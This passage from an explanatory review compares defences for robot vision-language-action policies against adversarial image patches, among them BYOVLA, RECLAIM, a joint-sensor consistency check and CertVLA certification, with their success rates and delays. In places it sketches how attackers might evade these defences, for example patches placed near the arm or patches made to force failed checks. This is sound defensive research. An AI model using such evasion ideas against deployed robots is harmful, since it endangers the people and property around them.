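| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 43.1% | 93.8% |
| All 17 disturbances | 62.6% | 64.0% | 76.6% |

BYOVLA raised average success by 4.0 points under image disturbances but did not raise it under the other types. It also took about 50 times as long to run as RobustVLA, which needed about 11 seconds per run, so BYOVLA needed roughly nine minutes.

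This comparison is probably unfair to BYOVLA. Guo and colleagues attribute the delay to repeated calls to outside models and to Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find sensitive regions. Hancock and colleagues had tested Grad-CAM as an alternative to their blurring check and found that it worked worse. They also called GPT-4o only once per run, which took under three seconds, and usually ran the remaining steps, which took about two seconds, only at the start. Many of the disturbances, such as dead pixels and image rotation, were also outside what BYOVLA was built for, because they involve no irrelevant object to paint out.

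Neither team tested it against an adversarial patch. BYOVLA might remove a printed card as clutter, but GPT-4o often overlooked pot lids on the stove in the OpenVLA trials. An attacker can also make a patch look like part of the scene. A check run only at the start would also miss a card held up later.

### RECLAIM: using the policy's own attention

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, clean patches from the image without any outside model. Their method, published in November 2026, relies on the fact that patches tend to attract attention. It works in three stages:

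1. **Find suspicious regions.** RECLAIM tracks which parts of the image hold the vision encoder's attention steadily over time. The arm and gripper attract attention too, so it calculates where they should appear from the joint angles and the camera's position, and discounts attention there. It keeps up to five regions.
2. **Try out edits.** It applies nine edits to each region, such as grey fill, blurring and repainting from the surrounding pixels, and runs the policy on each edited image.
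3. **Keep and recheck.** It applies the best edit for the next 20 control steps, then searches again. It remembers up to three earlier regions and tests them alongside the new ones. If the arm moves into the edited region or the action predictions become unusable, it drops the edit until the next search.

The score for an edit is

$$J=\frac{m_0-m}{m_0}+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}$$

where $m_0$ and $m$ are the region's share of attention before and after the edit, $\Delta H$ is the drop in the policy's uncertainty about its action, and $s$ is a scale measured on normal images. Suppose a patch holds 40% of the attention. Repainting lowers this to 8% and leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so it scores 0.80. Grey fill lowers it only to 12% but reduces the uncertainty by $s$, so it scores 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 and wins.

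Covering a bowl would also score well, because bowls attract attention too. RECLAIM therefore accepts an edit only if a different type of edit to the same region leaves the policy's attention to the rest of the scene much the same. If no edit passes, it leaves the image unchanged.

The table shows OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO, from 80 runs without a patch and 240 runs in each other row.

| Input | No defence | RECLAIM |
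|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| UADA patch with its pixels shuffled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| UADA | 0% | 52.9% |
| UPA | 8.8% | 38.3% |
| EDPA | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| Transferable patch of Lu, Yu and colleagues | 0% | 54.6% |

RECLAIM restored more than half of the lost success under three of the four attacks, with the same settings throughout. SARF did much better than RECLAIM under UADA, UPA and EDPA, and EDPA-AF mostly did worse, but the test set-ups were different. On a second policy, NORA, RECLAIM raised success under UADA only from 37.1% to 40.1%.

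With RECLAIM, clean success fell by only 1.3 points on average, but it fell from 50% to 30% on the Long suite. The Long figure comes from only 20 runs, but success on Long also fell by 25 points with the grey square and 25 with the shuffled patch, over 60 runs each, so the loss is probably real. A long task gives RECLAIM more chances to cover something the robot needs.

RECLAIM takes an average of 549 milliseconds per control step, compared with 265 for the undefended policy. Most steps take no longer than usual, but each full search takes 5.9 seconds, so the arm would spend about half its time waiting. In LIBERO the scene stands still while the policy computes, but a real person or conveyor belt would keep moving. PAD, an older cleaning method that uses a separate segmentation model, averaged 2.4 seconds per step and reached 40.8% under UADA.

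Searching at every step would be slower and much less effective. When Zhu and colleagues removed the third stage, success under UADA fell to 4.2%. They conclude that an edit has to stay in place for a while to keep the robot on course.

But searching only every 20 steps gives a new patch time to do damage. Wu and colleagues found that when they removed an EDPA patch 16 steps after it began to affect OpenVLA-OFT, only 64.9% of Long runs and 75.0% of Goal runs were still recoverable within the time limit.

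Zhu and colleagues generated all their test patches in advance, placed every one in the background, and don't report an attack optimized against RECLAIM. An attacker could look for a patch that misleads the policy without drawing much of its attention, or put the patch close to the arm, where RECLAIM discounts attention. Zhang and colleagues warn that cleaning methods slow the policy down and need tests against adaptive attacks.

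### Comparing the picture with the joint sensors

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* checks the camera image against the robot's joint sensors. A patch can change where the policy sees the arm, but not what those sensors measure. The defence uses the joint readings to calculate which image tiles should show the arm, then compares each tile's features with typical features of the robot and of the background. If the most robot-like tiles are far from the expected ones, it raises an alarm and masks the tiles that contribute most to the mismatch.

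UADA patches produced strongly robot-like features, as if a second arm had entered the picture. This fits Xu and colleagues' guess that OpenVLA's encoder overfits to the appearance of arms. The detector also remained effective in adaptive tests, but it needs a calibrated camera and joint readings that the attacker cannot alter. It could also miss a patch that leaves the arm's features intact.

Applying a defence only when a detector flags an attack can also limit the loss of success on clean inputs. Horiba and colleagues used a detector that missed 15% to 18% of patched steps but raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean ones. When they suppressed a single internal feature only on flagged steps, π0.5's clean success rate did not change, but SmolVLA's fell from 41.4% to 36.6%.

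### What a certificate proves

Every result so far depends on which patches the researchers tried. A certified defence proves that no patch up to a given size can change the output by more than a stated bound. PatchCleanser, an established method for image classifiers, covers the image with masks in many positions and compares the resulting labels. *CertMask* (2025) improves on its certified accuracy by up to 13.4%. A robot's actions are continuous, so two masked images almost never give exactly the same output, and the method needs a tolerance when comparing them.

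Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, supply one. (The team includes several developers of the transferable patches.) They place square masks of side $M$ at intervals of $s$ pixels, so that some mask completely covers any patch of side $P$ as long as

$$P\le M-s+1$$

In a 224-pixel image, masks of 75 pixels placed every 38 pixels cover any patch of up to 38 pixels. That takes five positions in each direction, or 25 masks.

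At each decision, CertVLA applies one mask and computes an action $\hat A$. It then adds each of the masks in turn as a second mask and checks that the action barely changes. One of those second masks must cover the patch, although nobody knows which. The action computed with that mask, $A^*$, owes nothing to the attacker. If every check passes, then

$$d(A^*,\hat A)\le \tau\,(Q+10^{-8})$$

where $d$ is the average difference between the two actions relative to each number's range, and $Q$ is the disagreement that this pair of masks normally causes on clean images (its 95th percentile). The tolerance $\tau$ comes from a separate set of clean runs. If $Q$ were 0.02 and $\tau$ were 2, the robot's action would on average be within about 4% of the range from one the patch could not influence.

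The basic certificate covers one chunk of actions. It extends to a whole run if every decision in the run passes, even if the patch moves between decisions. It holds for any patch that fits inside the assumed square in each camera's image, regardless of the patch's pattern or how the attacker made it.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It concerns the robot's actions. For it to imply that the robot completes the task, actions this close to the masked policy's choices must always lead to success, which Lu and colleagues assume as a separate condition. Even $A^*$ could be wrong if a mask hides the bowl.

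The certificate also applies only to runs that pass the checks. An attacker who cannot push a certified action past the bound can still try to make the checks fail, and CertVLA then carries out its best uncertified action. A cautious operator could have the robot stop instead, but an attacker could then use a patch to halt it at will.

Lu and colleagues set the tolerance so that up to half of clean runs may not be certified. Certifying more of them would require a larger tolerance, which would loosen the bound.

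The next table gives average success on LIBERO under patches and under adversarial textures on objects. "Certified" counts runs that succeeded and passed every check.

| Policy | Patch, completed | Patch, certified | Texture, completed | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
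| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

A different patch might cause more checks to fail, so the 94.0% for OpenVLA-OFT does not mean that 94% of runs would succeed under any patch. On a physical arm, π0.5 completed nine of ten runs without a patch, four with a patch, and six with the patch and CertVLA. Only three of those six were certified. Ten runs are too few to establish that CertVLA improved the success rate.

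The paper's main text gives no patch size for these headline results. Its sensitivity tests use a 38-pixel patch, about 3% of the image, smaller than the usual 5%. Both completed and certified runs became less common as the certified patch size grew.

It also doesn't report a success rate on clean images with the defence running. The defence probably reduces clean success only slightly for OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 94.0% of defended runs with a patch in view and normally completes about 97% with neither patch nor defence. The reduction could be larger for π0, which completed 83.5% of defended runs with a patch in view.

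The method needs much more computation than RECLAIM. With the 64 masks used in some of the tests, a decision takes at least 66 runs of the policy and could take more than 4,000. At OpenVLA's 265 milliseconds per run, 66 runs in sequence would take about 17 seconds. Processing several masked images at once would shorten this, as would using a policy that outputs chunks of actions.

Randomized smoothing offers another kind of certificate. It runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and proves that no sufficiently small change to the input can alter the most common answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models with open-ended output by sorting each response into a category, such as a command for a service robot. This approach is better suited to choosing between commands than to producing continuous arm movements,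 and to defending against small changes than against patches.

### Choosing between the three

| | Adversarial training | Run-time cleaning | Certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Mainly the kinds used in training | Patches or objects that the search can find | Any pattern within the assumed size |
| Training | 50,000 steps per policy for EDPA-AF | None, but some calibration | None required, but some calibration |
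| Added delay | None | About double on average for RECLAIM, with 5.9-second pauses | At least 66 policy runs per decision with 64 masks |
| Guarantee | None | None | A bound on each certified action |

Of the three defences, only adversarial training is clearly practical today for a robot that has to react quickly. It requires a training run for each policy, and its protection against new attacks is uncertain. Cleaning the image makes more sense when a developer cannot retrain the policy and the robot has time to pause. RECLAIM still needs access to the policy's attention and action probabilities, so it would not work with a policy reached only through a company's servers, whereas BYOVLA needs only the policy's outputs. A certificate is most useful for slow, high-stakes tasks in which the robot can safely stop when a check fails.

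No published study appears to combine adversarial training of a VLA with run-time cleaning or a certificate. The closest is the OpenVLA policy that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on images with two masks. The masks hide parts of the image without any search for a harmful pattern, so this was not adversarial training. Still, it suggests that training a policy to act consistently when part of the view is missing can make it easier to certify.

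Hardening and cleaning could also help each other, since a hardened encoder would limit the damage before cleaning starts. But they might interfere, because SARF trains the encoder so that patches attract less attention, and RECLAIM relies on that attention to find them. A patch that still does some harm to a SARF policy could therefore be harder for RECLAIM to find. A developer would have to test the two together against patches optimized for the combination.
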